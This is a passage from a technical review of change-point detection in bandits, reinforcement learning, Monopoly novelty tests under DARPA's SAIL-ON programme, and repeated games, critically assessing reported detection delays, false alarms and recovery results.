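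Suk and Kpotufe gave an algorithm whose regret grows as $\sqrt{KLT}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $L$ is the number of significant shifts. The algorithm doesn't need to know $L$. It still has to explore, so it schedules extra rounds of exploration at random times and for varying lengths. If only 4 of 100 changes are significant, the main term in the bound is about a fifth of what it would be if all 100 were.

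Huang and colleagues chose to restart after any detected change. They argue that finding out whether the best option has changed takes about as much effort as relearning the bandit. They also cite experiments in which resetting only the affected options brought no clear benefit. Their argument is strongest when most changes affect the best choice. In a game where many payoffs fluctuate harmlessly, counting only significant shifts gives a much better guarantee.

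The approaches also differ in what the designer has to know or assume.

| Approach | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|
| Sliding window or discounting | Roughly how often changes come |
| M-UCB | The number or size of the changes |
| Modular bandit procedures | Nothing about the number or size of changes, but the guarantee needs them to be far enough apart |
| MASTER | Nothing about the changes, but the proof of its guarantee contains an error |
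| DARLING | The possible states and actions, or known features of them; the guarantee also needs well-separated changes and states that random play can reach |
| Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm | Nothing about the changes, but it covers only bandits |
| EG-MPT | A list of parts that can fail, at most one fault, and a model of how a fault looks |

An opponent that chooses when to change can also exploit a fixed probing schedule. If it works out that every fortieth round is a test, it can play as before in those rounds and differently in the rest. Probing at random times makes this harder, because an opponent that moves at the same time as the agent can't tell which rounds are tests.

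## Simulation experiments: learning agents whose environment changes

In a simulator, researchers choose when the environment changes, so they can measure how late an alarm comes, count the false alarms before the change and track the agent's score afterwards. The tests of DARLING and of dormant motor faults worked this way, as do the experiments below. But researchers also choose what changes, and they mostly choose a few large, abrupt changes. A detector that detects doubled gravity within seconds may still miss a joint that stiffens over months, and simulations can't show how often either change happens in practice.

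The agents in these experiments are usually still learning, so a detector has to distinguish changes in the environment from the drift that learning causes. The difficulty depends on which signal the detector monitors.

### Prediction errors

An agent that has a model of its environment can compare the model's predictions with what happens next. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) introduced MBCD (Model-Based RL Context Detection), which does this. MBCD keeps a separate model and policy for each set of conditions it has met, such as a healthy robot and a robot with a faulty joint. Each model is an ensemble of neural networks that predicts the next state and reward and estimates how uncertain those predictions are.

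After every step, MBCD updates a CUSUM score for each stored model, based on the likelihood ratio between that model and the one in use. If a score passes the threshold, the agent switches to that model and its policy. One more score covers conditions that no stored model fits. It compares the current model with an imaginary one whose prediction misses the actual outcome by $\delta$ standard deviations. For a single predicted quantity, each step adds

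$$\frac{z^2-\delta^2}{2},$$

where $z$ is the current model's error in standard deviations. With $\delta$ = 2, an error of one standard deviation subtracts 1.5 and an error of four adds 6. When this score passes the threshold, the agent starts a new model.

Alegre and colleagues set the threshold at 100, which in theory gives an ARL of about $10^{43}$ steps. With errors of four standard deviations, the score still reaches the threshold in 17 steps. The theory assumes the agent knows the distributions, but MBCD has to learn them. A model trained on little data makes large errors even in an unchanged environment, so after each switch the agent waits until its networks mostly agree before it starts monitoring.

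The main test used Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that sometimes faced a headwind, a faulty joint or a new target speed. Alegre and colleagues report alarms within a few steps of a change, and the robot reused its stored policies when old conditions returned. After training, they changed the conditions every 25 steps, and the robot's total reward stayed close to that of an agent that knew every change immediately. MBCD never made a separate model for the headwind, because the wind hardly affected the robot's movement. The calm-weather policy also worked in the wind, so the robot lost little reward. Alegre and colleagues present the results as graphs of single scores and rewards and don't count false alarms.

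In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) applied CUSUM to DreamerV3, an agent that learns one model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. CUSUM monitors the model's prediction loss, which measures how much each new observation changes the model's estimate of the current state.

This loss also drifts while the agent learns. For example, a better policy may take a robot into states that the model knows less well, and the loss then rises although the robot and its surroundings are the same. A detector with a fixed baseline adds up this rise and eventually raises a false alarm. Yang's detector uses a rolling baseline instead. Every 100 frames it takes the current loss, subtracts the mean of 100 recent values and divides by their standard deviation. The result, $z_t$, goes into the score

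$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5),$$

and the detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 8. The baseline lags five values behind, so a sudden jump doesn't immediately become part of it.

A jump of three standard deviations adds 2.5 to the score per value, which triggers an alarm at the fourth value, or after 400 frames. The baseline is on average about 55 values old, so a loss that takes more than 11,000 frames to climb by one standard deviation stays within 0.5 standard deviations of it, and the score has no upward trend. The detector can therefore avoid alarms from gradual learning, but it would also miss a motor that wears out gradually.

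Yang trained a simulated two-legged walker for 150,000 frames and later doubled gravity. In three runs, the detector raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after the change and no false alarms before it. If these runs followed the paper's general schedule, the detector had only about 40,000 frames in which to raise a false alarm. For independent, normally distributed losses with a known mean and spread, its settings would give an average run length (ARL) of about 1.9 million frames before a false alarm. Successive losses in real training are correlated, which makes false alarms more frequent. Yang leaves calibrating the detector to a target false-alarm rate for future work.

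### Discarding the data or the model

DreamerV3 trains on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. After a change, most of the buffer comes from conditions that no longer exist. Yang compared three responses. The first agent kept everything and continued training. The second cut its buffer from about 150,000 records to the latest 10,000, so new experience replaced the old within about 10,000 frames. The third reset the part of its model that predicts how states evolve, much as MBCD starts a new model. All three kept their policies and their way of encoding observations.

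The table shows the average score per episode after gravity was doubled and after motor strength was halved. In these comparisons the agents responded at the exact moment of the change, so detection delay did not affect the scores.

| Change | Frames since the change | Discard nothing | Discard the model | Discard old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled gravity | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Doubled gravity | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
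| Half motor strength | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Half motor strength | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding old data led to the fastest recovery. The agent that reset its model crashed a second time while it relearned the dynamics, but it had almost caught up by the later period. Yang also ran the gravity test with the detector deciding when to respond. In the later period, the agent that discarded old data scored 203 points more than the one that kept it all, the same margin as with perfect timing. There is no matching result for the weakened motors.

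None of these agents regained the walker's pre-change score of about 900. Walking may be harder under doubled gravity, but without an agent trained under those conditions from the start, it is hard to know how much of the gap better adaptation could close.

It is also unclear whether the reset agent still trained on the old data. Yang writes that the reset replaced the step of discarding data, which suggests that the agent kept the old data. But Yang also writes that the two responses differed only in whether the agent lost its learned dynamics, which suggests that both discarded the data. If the reset agent recovered even though it kept the old data, that would cast doubt on Yang's explanation that old data held back the agent that kept everything.

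Forgetting hurt performance when the change was milder. With gravity raised by half, the agent that kept all its data returned to about 900, while the one that discarded data levelled off at about 716. Much of the old experience was still valid, so discarding it left the agent with less to learn from. An agent would therefore need to estimate the size of a change as well as its timing. Yang suggests using the CUSUM statistic to decide how much to forget, but did not test this.

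All these results come from one walking task with three runs per condition. The three runs started from the same trained agent, so the differences between them reflect only what happened afterwards. An agent that had learned a different gait might have coped much better or worse with doubled gravity.

### Weak evidence that adds up

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that detectors should accumulate anomaly scores over time instead of judging each step separately. Their example is a smudge on a camera lens, which may distort each image too little to stand out but distorts every image in a similar way.

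The detector DEXTER was tested on agents trained on observations with random noise. In the tests, the noise became correlated over time but no larger. In one version, most of the error in each reading carried over to the next. DEXTER computes many statistics from the last ten observations, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values, and scores how easily these can be separated from the statistics of the training data. A version called DEXTER+C feeds the scores into CUSUM.

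In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, DEXTER+C took an average of 13 steps to detect this change at a medium noise level, while the same CUSUM rule applied to prediction errors took 133. For severe changes to Cartpole's physics or controls, the rule based on prediction errors raised an alarm within one to three steps, while DEXTER+C took at least 50. Both detectors accumulated their scores, so accumulation alone can't explain these differences. Accumulation helps only if the change raises the average score. The tables of detection times leave out single-step rules, so they don't show how much time accumulation saves.

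The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. Nasvytis and colleagues aimed for a false alarm in 1% of unchanged episodes but report no measured rate. Their published procedure sets the threshold using a running total that can fall below zero, but the detector uses a total that resets at zero and is therefore always at least as high. If the experiments followed this procedure, the threshold was too low and the false-alarm rate was probably above 1%. In eight of ten comparisons on standard test changes, DEXTER+C took longer to detect the severe version of a change than the mild one, although the KL divergence would normally lead one to expect the reverse.

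### Rewards

Rewards are the easiest signal to monitor because every learning agent already receives them, but they also change as the agent improves. Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri, in *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), corrected for this by estimating how one fixed policy would have scored in an earlier and a later batch of episodes. If the fixed policy would have chosen a sequence of actions twice as often as the agent did, an episode with that sequence counts double. Since both estimates are for the same policy, a difference between them points to a change in the environment. The correction is reliable only if the agent's policies in the two batches are fairly similar.

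A statistical test compares the two estimates. The detector adds 1 to its score if they differ significantly and subtracts 1 otherwise, never going below zero. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 3. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the score takes about 8,000 tests on average to reach 3 by chance.

Canonaco and colleagues tested this on a pendulum and on a car that has to climb out of a valley. The change was a velocity offset that grew over 15 to 30 training iterations. They ran each test 50 times and detected every change with no false alarms. The average delays were 3.7 to 4.8 iterations of 100 episodes each, or roughly 370 to 480 episodes.

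The set-up made detection easier than it would usually be. During monitoring, the agent learned at a very low rate, so its policy hardly changed. There were only 20 tests before each change, which left little opportunity for false alarms. The method alternates between collecting reference data for ten iterations and testing for ten, and every change began at the start of a testing period. If a sudden change came at the start of a collecting period instead, the detector would compare changed data only with other changed data and would miss it.

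An agent can correct for changes in its own policy, but it usually doesn't know its partners' policies. In the game that Saberi Khomami and Vassileva used, the speaker and the listener both kept learning throughout, so the speaker might, for example, start using a different message for red. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva counted every alarm before their planned change as false, but some may have been correct responses to a partner's new behaviour, and the shared reward gives no way to tell which.

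Their detector raised about 12 alarms in the 20,000 episodes after the reward rule changed, hardly more than in the 20,000 before. It was also very sensitive to its settings, as these averages from three runs with changed landmark colours show.

| Episodes averaged | Weight on the newest change in score | Delay in episodes | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.67 | 262 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 674 | 21 |
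| 10 | 0.67 | 1,100 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 142 | 44 |
| 8 | 1 | no detection | 0 |

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva chose the first row as the best balance, apparently from these same runs, so the delay could easily be longer in new runs. Averaging over ten episodes instead of eight quadrupled the delay.

### Several signals at once

Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *BAPR*, combined the reward with two signals from inside the agent. One is the disagreement among its ten estimates of future reward. The other compares the size of its networks' weights with the size of the weights in a copy that changes more slowly. A weighted sum of the three, called surprise, is the input to Adams and MacKay's run-length method. When the method suggests a change, the agent becomes more cautious by avoiding actions on which its ten estimates disagree.

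BAPR assumes that surprises vary more in longer runs, so a large surprise moves probability towards long runs. The agent becomes cautious when the expected run length rises above its recent average. Unlike in standard change-point detection, the run length therefore doesn't estimate the time since the last change.

In one run with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the physical conditions switched 22 times, every 60 training iterations on average. BAPR detected 13 of the switches, with a median delay of 13 iterations. Zhang and Zheng counted a switch as detected if the method's uncertainty rose above its earlier level within 50 iterations. They don't report how often the uncertainty rose when nothing had changed, so some of the 13 detections may be coincidences.

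Without change-point detection, the Half-Cheetah agent's average score fell from 17,862 to 14,152. The first figure comes from five runs and the second from three, and the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance. Removing the network that identifies the current conditions had a clearer effect, cutting the score to 9,392. But that network was trained with simulator labels for the current conditions, which an agent in an unfamiliar game wouldn't have.

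False alarms may have lowered BAPR's score on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. Zhang and Zheng suggest that a stumble can look like a change and make the agent cautious just when it needs to recover its balance. BAPR scored 317, compared with 363 for a similar agent without change detection. But every method they tried did badly on this robot, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Old data also hurt performance here. In one version, the agent stored its current beliefs about run length and conditions with each piece of experience. The early beliefs were mostly noise, but they stayed in the replay buffer and the agent kept learning from them. Over five Half-Cheetah runs, this version averaged 15,894, compared with 17,862 when the agent used only its latest beliefs.

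### The agent's own behaviour

A robot that walks from flat ground onto a mountain changes its speed and direction, so its behaviour can also reveal a change in terrain. *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a detector called BADA. After each round of play, a neural network turns the recent sequences of states, actions and rewards into a cloud of points. BADA then measures the Wasserstein distance between this cloud and the previous round's, which is the least average movement needed to turn one into the other.

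To test whether the distance is large, BADA shuffles the points between the two clouds many times and measures the distance after each shuffle. It raises an alarm if few shuffles give a distance as large as the original. BADA then gives the agent an extra incentive to behave differently from before, with a stronger incentive for larger changes.

The shuffling test limits false alarms only if the agent behaves the same way in both rounds when the environment is unchanged. Learning breaks this condition because each training update can alter the policy. Even for an agent that had stopped learning, the test would raise a false alarm about once every 20 rounds at a 5% significance level.

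Zihe Liu and colleagues ran their experiments in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, with changes such as dimmer lighting, fewer enemies or a differently shaped map. They report F1 scores, which equal 1 if every alarm is correct and the detector misses no change. Across four scenarios, BADA scored between 0.78 and 0.95, and a detector based on short-term and long-term rewards scored between 0.35 and 0.80. The gap was largest when only the appearance of the medical kits changed. BADA scored lowest when there were fewer enemies, a change that had a less immediate effect on the agent's behaviour. The F1 scores do not measure how long detection took.

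In another test, the agents learned the exact change points. They then recovered faster with BADA's incentive than by restarting training from scratch. Like Yang's results, this suggests that an agent loses useful knowledge if it discards everything after a change.

BADA became less accurate when changes came more often. Its F1 score was 0.89 with two changes in a run, 0.78 with four and 0.56 with nine. With nine changes, the agent often had too little time to settle into a stable way of playing, so its behaviour was still erratic when the next change came.

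## Game experiments: agents facing changed rules

Monopoly's rulebook fixes every price, rent and fine, so an experimenter can change one rule and know exactly what an alert player should notice. The largest set of such experiments came from SAIL-ON, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), criticised earlier studies in which researchers invented the changes that their own systems had to handle. In SAIL-ON, therefore, some teams built software that alters a game or task, others built agents that had to cope with the changes, and a government team checked the results.

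DARPA's SAIL-ON programme began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020). It is now over, according to DARPA's programme page, *SAIL-ON*. Its main Monopoly results date from 2021 to 2023, and the agents relied largely on handwritten rules and strategies.

### Monopoly with hidden changes

Kejriwal and Thomas built GNOME, a Monopoly simulator, at the University of Southern California for SAIL-ON. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes how it worked around 2020. In GNOME, an agent built by another team plays three opponents that follow fixed strategies. Players roll two dice to move around 40 squares, buy properties and charge each other rent, and the last player with money wins.

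Each test is a tournament. In a 40-game tournament, for example, the first nine games might follow the normal rules and the other 31 might all contain the same change. The agent's developers don't know what the change is or when it will start, and the agent can't stop playing to retrain. The evaluators had about 45 to 50 changes to choose from.

An attribute change gives an existing object's attribute a new value. For example, Boardwalk turns from blue to lime green. Players may build only on a colour group they own completely, so Boardwalk's owner can now build there without also buying Park Place. A class change adds a new kind of object or action, such as a new type of building. A representation change rearranges the board.

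The agent sends a signal when it is confident that something has changed. A tournament counts as a correct detection if the agent's first signal comes after the change. This score ignores the detection delay, so a signal in the last game counts as much as one in the first game after the change. The evaluators also compare the agent's share of wins before and after the change.

### Checking every move against the rules

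An agent that knows the rules exactly can treat any mismatch between its prediction and the result as a change. If Boardwalk has always cost \$400 and a player now pays \$500 for it, the old rules gave that payment a probability of zero, so the likelihood ratio is infinite and one observation is enough to detect the change. The agent needs no alarm threshold, and it can't raise a false alarm as long as its rules and its record of the game are correct.

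Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021), in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, stored an agent's knowledge of Monopoly in two graphs. One holds facts, such as a property's price, and the other holds rules of the form "if these facts hold and a player does this, that fact changes". For example, a roll of 5 from Baltic Avenue takes the player to Vermont Avenue. After each step, the agent extracts the facts from the new position, and a new or missing link in the graph triggers an alarm.

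In *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023) wrote the rules as a logic program, which can also work out what changed. Suppose a player with \$500 pays the fine to leave jail, which is normally \$50. The program predicts that the player will have \$450, but the player has \$477. The agent then deletes the fact that the fine is \$50, considers every value from \$1 to \$500, and rejects all but \$23, the only fine that would leave \$477. It puts this value into its model of the game and plans its next moves with the corrected model.

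This reasoning assumes that only one thing has changed. A fine of \$50 with a new \$27 refund would also leave the player with \$477. The evaluators avoided this ambiguity by making only one change per tournament.

### How many changes the agents detected

In a blind test by the University of Southern California team, Peng and colleagues' agent detected 73.8% of the changes, each in a single step, and raised no false alarms. Its win rate didn't always fall when it missed a change, so some of the missed changes may not have required a new strategy.

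*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports results by type of change for another agent, built at Arizona State and Tufts universities. The evaluators graded each change as easy, medium or hard.

| Type of change | Detected (easy / medium / hard) | Best competitor (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|
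| Class | 40% / 47% / 48% | 20% / 20% / 24% |
| Attribute | 90% / 90% / 75% | 80% / 90% / 20% |
| Representation | 52% / 32% / 32% | 3% / 13% / 20% |

Detecting changes and playing well did not always coincide. The agent won 76% of its games under the normal rules. After hard representation changes it won 82%, although it detected only a third of them. After hard class changes it won only 29%. The best competitor won 43% after those changes, although no competitor detected more than 24% of them.

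The detection rates are less certain than they appear in the table. *An Architecture for Novelty Handling in a Multi-Agent Stochastic Environment* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same two universities, reports detection rates of 31% for class changes, 72% for attribute changes and 23% for representation changes. Its win rates after the change exactly match the 2021 averages for each type, so both papers probably describe the same evaluation. But its detection rates are 13 to 15 percentage points lower than the 2021 averages, and it is unclear why.

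The 2023 agent did much better. The outside evaluators tested more than 60 changes in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games, and they classified the changes in a new way. Action changes affect what a player can do, such as choosing to stay in jail. Interaction changes affect dealings between players, such as loans. Relation changes affect how objects depend on one another, such as a rule that a player must build equally on every property in a colour group. Thai and colleagues report wins relative to a baseline of 65%, which are converted back into win rates in the table.

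| Type of change | Difficulty | Detected | Games won before | Games won after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Easy | 100% | 92% | 99% |
| Action | Medium | 100% | 84% | 88% |
| Action | Hard | 100% | 89% | 93% |
| Interaction | Easy | 100% | 81% | 85% |
| Interaction | Medium | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Interaction | Hard | 100% | 79% | 74% |
| Relation | Easy | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Relation | Medium | 100% | 86% | 79% |
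| Relation | Hard | 80% | 98% | 94% |

The agent raised no false alarms. It missed a fifth of the hard relation changes because it never took the actions that would have revealed them. For example, a new rule about building on the green properties has no effect on an agent that never owns the whole green group.

The win rates are weaker evidence of recovery. The agent's win rate before the change ranged from 79% to 98% across rows, even though all those games followed the normal rules. The win rates before and after the change differ by at most seven points, which could easily be chance. It is also unclear how many of the changes would have hurt an agent that ignored them.

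Thai and colleagues' own comparison is more informative on that point. They ran the same planning agent with and without the component that detects changes and updates the model. With it, the agent won 83% of games after action changes, 82% after relation changes and 90% after interaction changes, compared with 76%, 68% and 73% without it. The component therefore raised the win rate by roughly 7 to 17 percentage points, in tests where the researchers chose the changes themselves.

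Peng and colleagues also measured recovery, but without the detector. They raised the price of some properties to \$1,499 or cut the rent to zero, then retrained two learning agents. The win rate against a fixed opponent fell from about 48% to 25% and then returned to about 50% for both agents. The agent that used a knowledge graph recovered faster. Peng and colleagues also proposed that the agent practise in imaginary games under the new rules, but this experiment didn't test that idea.

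### What the agents were given

These detection rates depend on two advantages that a player in an unfamiliar game would not have. The agents started with a complete account of the normal rules, or had played enough to learn one, and the simulator gave them an exact record of each position. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues explain that this record included some attributes directly. An agent can detect a change in a recorded price just by comparing two numbers.

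Comparing predictions with results is much less reliable when the record contains errors. If a faulty camera misreads one cash balance in 10,000, an agent that reacts to every mismatch will raise a false alarm about once every 10,000 readings. Mistakes in the agent's model of the rules also cause false alarms. Peng and colleagues had their agent learn the rules from 200 turns of one game, and its predictions for another game were far better than guesses but never perfect. An agent with such a model again needs statistics to decide how many errors are normal.

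The 2023 test also provides little evidence about the logic program itself, because the program was too slow for tournaments and Thai and colleagues replaced it with ordinary Python code that used the simulator. The high scores therefore support the method of comparing predictions with results, regardless of the language in which the rules are written.

It is also hard to tell how much the method improved between 2021 and 2023. The evaluators changed their categories, and Kejriwal and Thomas write that they periodically released some of the changes they had used so that teams could improve. Each new evaluation's changes stayed secret, but developers could learn what kinds of changes to expect.

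The agents didn't explore in search of changes either. When Thai and colleagues tested the 2022 version themselves, they found average delays of 0.1 to 0.2 games for new objects and for changes that take effect without any action by the player. Changes to the conditions or effects of actions took about 2.5 games, because someone first had to take the action.

### A loaded die never breaks a rule

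Suppose one die now lands on six a third of the time instead of a sixth, and the other five faces remain equally likely. Every roll is still possible under the old rules, so an agent that looks for contradictions will never raise an alarm. It has to add up weak evidence instead. Each six adds 0.693 to the log likelihood ratio, and each other number subtracts 0.223. The KL divergence is

$$D = \frac13\log\frac{1/3}{1/6} + \frac23\log\frac{2/3}{5/6} \approx 0.082.$$

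For an ARL of 10,000 rolls, the usual formula gives a delay of 9.21/0.082, or about 112 rolls. If the agent doesn't know which face might be loaded, it can watch for all six possibilities at once. To keep the same ARL, it raises each threshold by log 6, and the delay becomes about 134 rolls. If it sees only the total of both dice, the KL divergence falls to 0.026, and the delay for a die known to favour six rises to about 356 throws.

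Even so, 112 throws would be early in a Monopoly game. With four players throwing in turn, each would have circled the board about five times. In the games with extra dice that Kejriwal and Thomas demonstrated, players typically circled the board 200 to 500 times. The agent can also collect the evidence without changing its own play, because it can watch everyone's dice.

A missing Chance card is harder to detect than a new one, which contradicts the old rules the first time someone draws it. An agent can notice a missing card only because it doesn't appear over many draws. If the deck normally has 16 cards and each draw is random, removing one card gives a KL divergence of log(16/15), or 0.065, per draw. An agent that suspects that particular card would need about 143 draws to detect the change. Only three of the 40 squares call for a Chance card, so those draws might take around 1,900 dice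 throws.

Peng and colleagues recognised that an agent must monitor frequencies to detect changes to dice and decks. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent did this for dice with a Dirichlet distribution, which represents uncertainty about a set of proportions, such as the chances of the six faces. But they report no separate detection rate for loaded dice. An estimate updated this way also adapts slowly to a change. If an agent has seen 100 sixes in 600 fair rolls and then 37 in 112 loaded ones, a flat Dirichlet prior gives an estimate of 137/712, or 19%, although the true chance is now 33%. A change-point detector lets the agent discard the 600 old rolls.

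Haliem, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2021), in *Novelty Detection and Adaptation*, proposed a method for detecting when a game has changed. It converts the agent's recent experience into proportions, such as the share of rolls landing on each die face in successive batches. For every possible split of this record, it fits one Dirichlet distribution to the data before the split and another to the data after it. If the best split explains the data better than a single distribution by more than a threshold, the agent raises an alarm and treats that split as the change-point.

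Haliem and colleagues reported no experiment, so their proposal provides no evidence about detection delays or false alarms. In one of their two dice examples, a six gives the player an extra turn, and in the other, a one moves the player three squares. Either change would contradict the old rules as soon as the number came up, so the examples don't show why an agent needs change-point detection.

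### A related method in smart homes

A later SAIL-ON project tested a similar combination outside games. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues) presents OTACON, which monitors a program that recognises people's activities from sensors in their homes. OTACON models normal sensor data with Dirichlet processes, which group data without fixing the number of groups in advance. It calculates the surprisal, $-\log p(x)$, of each new observation $x$, and a change-point detector monitors these values. After an alarm, OTACON estimates when the change happened and retrains the program on data collected since then.

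Each trial covered 200 days, with a change between days 30 and 50. The test most like spotting a loaded die simulated cold weather, which makes motion sensors go off at random more often. As with the die, any single reading could also occur under normal conditions. OTACON detected this change in 57% of trials, with an average delay of 36.5 days, and raised an early false alarm in 11%. It detected visitors in the home in 91% of trials, with an average delay of less than a day.

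A simpler detector did better in the cold-weather test. It compared the recent distribution of each measurement with the older one and raised an alarm when at least 60% of the measurements had changed. It detected the change in 90% of trials, with false alarms in 9% and an average delay of 30 days. But Holder and colleagues had to tune its settings to get reasonable results, and it raised false alarms in 63% to 88% of trials for five of the other seven types of change. All five used data from two of the four homes, so settings that worked in one home failed in another.

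These results show that the combination can detect gradual evidence of a changed environment, but not how well it would work in a game, because OTACON's predictions had no effect on what people did.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*The Othello AI Arena* (2025) uses changed boards and capture rules to test how quickly a system can adapt. In one trial, a human participant moved from a board with blocked squares to an identical one where pieces could capture across them. The participant soon noticed that moves no longer had the expected results. When they suspected a rule change, they used the first game to try different moves, which the Monopoly agents did not do. The trial involved only one person and did not measure detection delay or a false-alarm rate.

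Language-model agents can also check results against what they believe about the rules. One such agent, in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), has an explicit trigger that fires when an observation contradicts its current explanation. The trigger fired before every successful adaptation to a new rule, and in the five sets of tests, 90.5% to 100% of the times it fired led to successful adaptation. These figures don't show how many changes the trigger missed in the episodes where the agent failed to adapt.

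*Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026), a later study by GNOME's creators, tests agents that never adapt. It covers 30 fixed strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under 20 changed sets of payoffs, and ten poker strategies under five rule changes, such as letting a straight beat a flush. For each change, the paper reports how far scores moved on average across all pairs of players, counting gains and losses alike. This measures how much a change disrupts the competition when no agent responds to it. It can help experimenters choose changes that matter, but it doesn't test whether an agent would notice them.

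## Repeated games: telling changed payoffs from changed opponents

The Monopoly agents faced opponents with fixed strategies, so any surprise had to come from a change in the rules. In most games the other players can change too, and an agent that mistakes one kind of change for the other will learn the wrong thing. It should apply what it learned about a new payoff rule to the next opponent, but not what it learned about the last opponent's habits.

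The earlier rock-paper-scissors example showed that a changed opponent and a changed payoff can lower the average score by the same amount. Matching pennies shows how to tell them apart. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher gets a point if the coins match, and the other player gets it if they differ. Suppose the opponent has shown heads half the time, so playing heads has earned the matcher an average of 0.5 points a round. Then the average falls to 0.3. The opponent may have started showing heads only 30% of the time, or a match may now be worth 0.6 points instead of 1.

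| What the matcher can watch | Opponent shows heads 30% of the time | A match pays 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff from heads | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Individual payoffs from heads | 1 in 30% of rounds, otherwise 0 | 0.6 in 50% of rounds, otherwise 0 |
| Payoff when both show heads | 1 | 0.6 |
| Opponent's share of heads | 30% | 50% |
| Average payoff from tails | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The last row shows why the cause matters. The matcher should switch to tails if the opponent has changed, but switching gains nothing if the payoffs have changed.

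Tracking the payoff for each pair of moves separately from the frequency of the opponent's moves distinguishes a changed payoff from a changed opponent. A payoff of 0.6 was impossible under the old rule, so the first match, which takes two rounds on average to occur, reveals the new rule. A shift in the opponent's play from 50% to 30% heads is as hard to detect as the loaded die in Monopoly, with a delay of about 112 rounds for an ARL of 10,000.

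Both changes can also happen together, because an opponent who learns of new payoffs may start to play differently. The order of the alarms is then poor evidence of which change came first, because the payoff alarm comes much sooner than the opponent alarm.

### When the opponent's moves are hidden

In this example, a player who sees only their own moves and payoffs can still tell the causes apart, because a payoff of 0.6 is new. That clue is missing if payoffs are always 0 or 1. If a match now pays 1 point with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, playing heads wins in 30% of rounds, the same rate as against an opponent who shows heads 30% of the time.

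The matcher can find out whether the opponent or the payoffs changed by playing tails, which would win 70% of rounds if the opponent had changed but only 30% if the payoffs had. About 14 rounds should give odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the right answer.

Some payoff changes defeat even probing. Suppose the opponent still shows heads half the time, but heads against heads now pays 1 with probability 0.6, and tails against heads, which used to pay nothing, pays 1 with probability 0.4. Heads wins 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of rounds, and tails wins 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%. These are the same figures as for an opponent who shows heads 30% of the time. In general, a player with hidden opponents observes only

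$$q(r \mid a) = \sum_b \pi(b)\,p(r \mid a,b),$$

the probability of payoff $r$ after their own move $a$. Different combinations of the opponent's strategy $\pi$ and the payoff rule $p$ can produce the same $q$. If both explanations fit every move equally well, no amount of data from this opponent can decide between them. The right reply is tails in either case, so the ambiguity does no harm until the opponent leaves or something else changes.

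### Detectors of opponent changes

Most work on opponents who switch strategies assumes fixed payoffs. In their survey, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort methods for handling changing players into five groups: ignoring the changes, forgetting old data, preparing for particular opponents, learning models of opponents, and reasoning about what other players are thinking. The detectors below come from the last three groups.

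*Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) introduced DriftER, which learns an MDP that includes the opponent's behaviour and uses it to predict the next state. DriftER tracks the share of wrong predictions and the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval around it. The version in *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) raises an alarm when that limit has risen $n$ times in a row, then learns a new model.

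The upper limit rises after every wrong prediction and falls after every correct one, so this rule signals a switch after $n$ wrong predictions in a row. If 20% of predictions are wrong before a switch and $n$ is 5, false alarms come about every 3,900 rounds. If the switch makes 70% of predictions wrong, DriftER detects it after about 17 rounds, close to CUSUM's delay. If it makes only 40% wrong, DriftER needs about 160 rounds, roughly twice as many as CUSUM.

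DriftER's theorem assumes that the opponent never switches while the agent is learning, and that the opponent makes a mistake or explores with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in any round. The theorem sets $n$ in proportion to $\log\delta/\log\varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error. For $\varepsilon$ = 10% and $\delta$ = 1%, the ratio is 2. But an opponent who errs in 10% of rounds will err twice in a row about every 110 rounds, so $\delta$ can't be the chance of a false alarm over a whole game.

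The 2015 test used PowerTAC, a simulated energy market, where a rival buyer switched to a higher fixed price limit halfway through. DriftER detected the switch faster and made more profit than an earlier method that compared models at fixed intervals. However, it detected changes by tracking whether bids succeeded, and an energy shortage could make bids fail just as a higher rival bid does.

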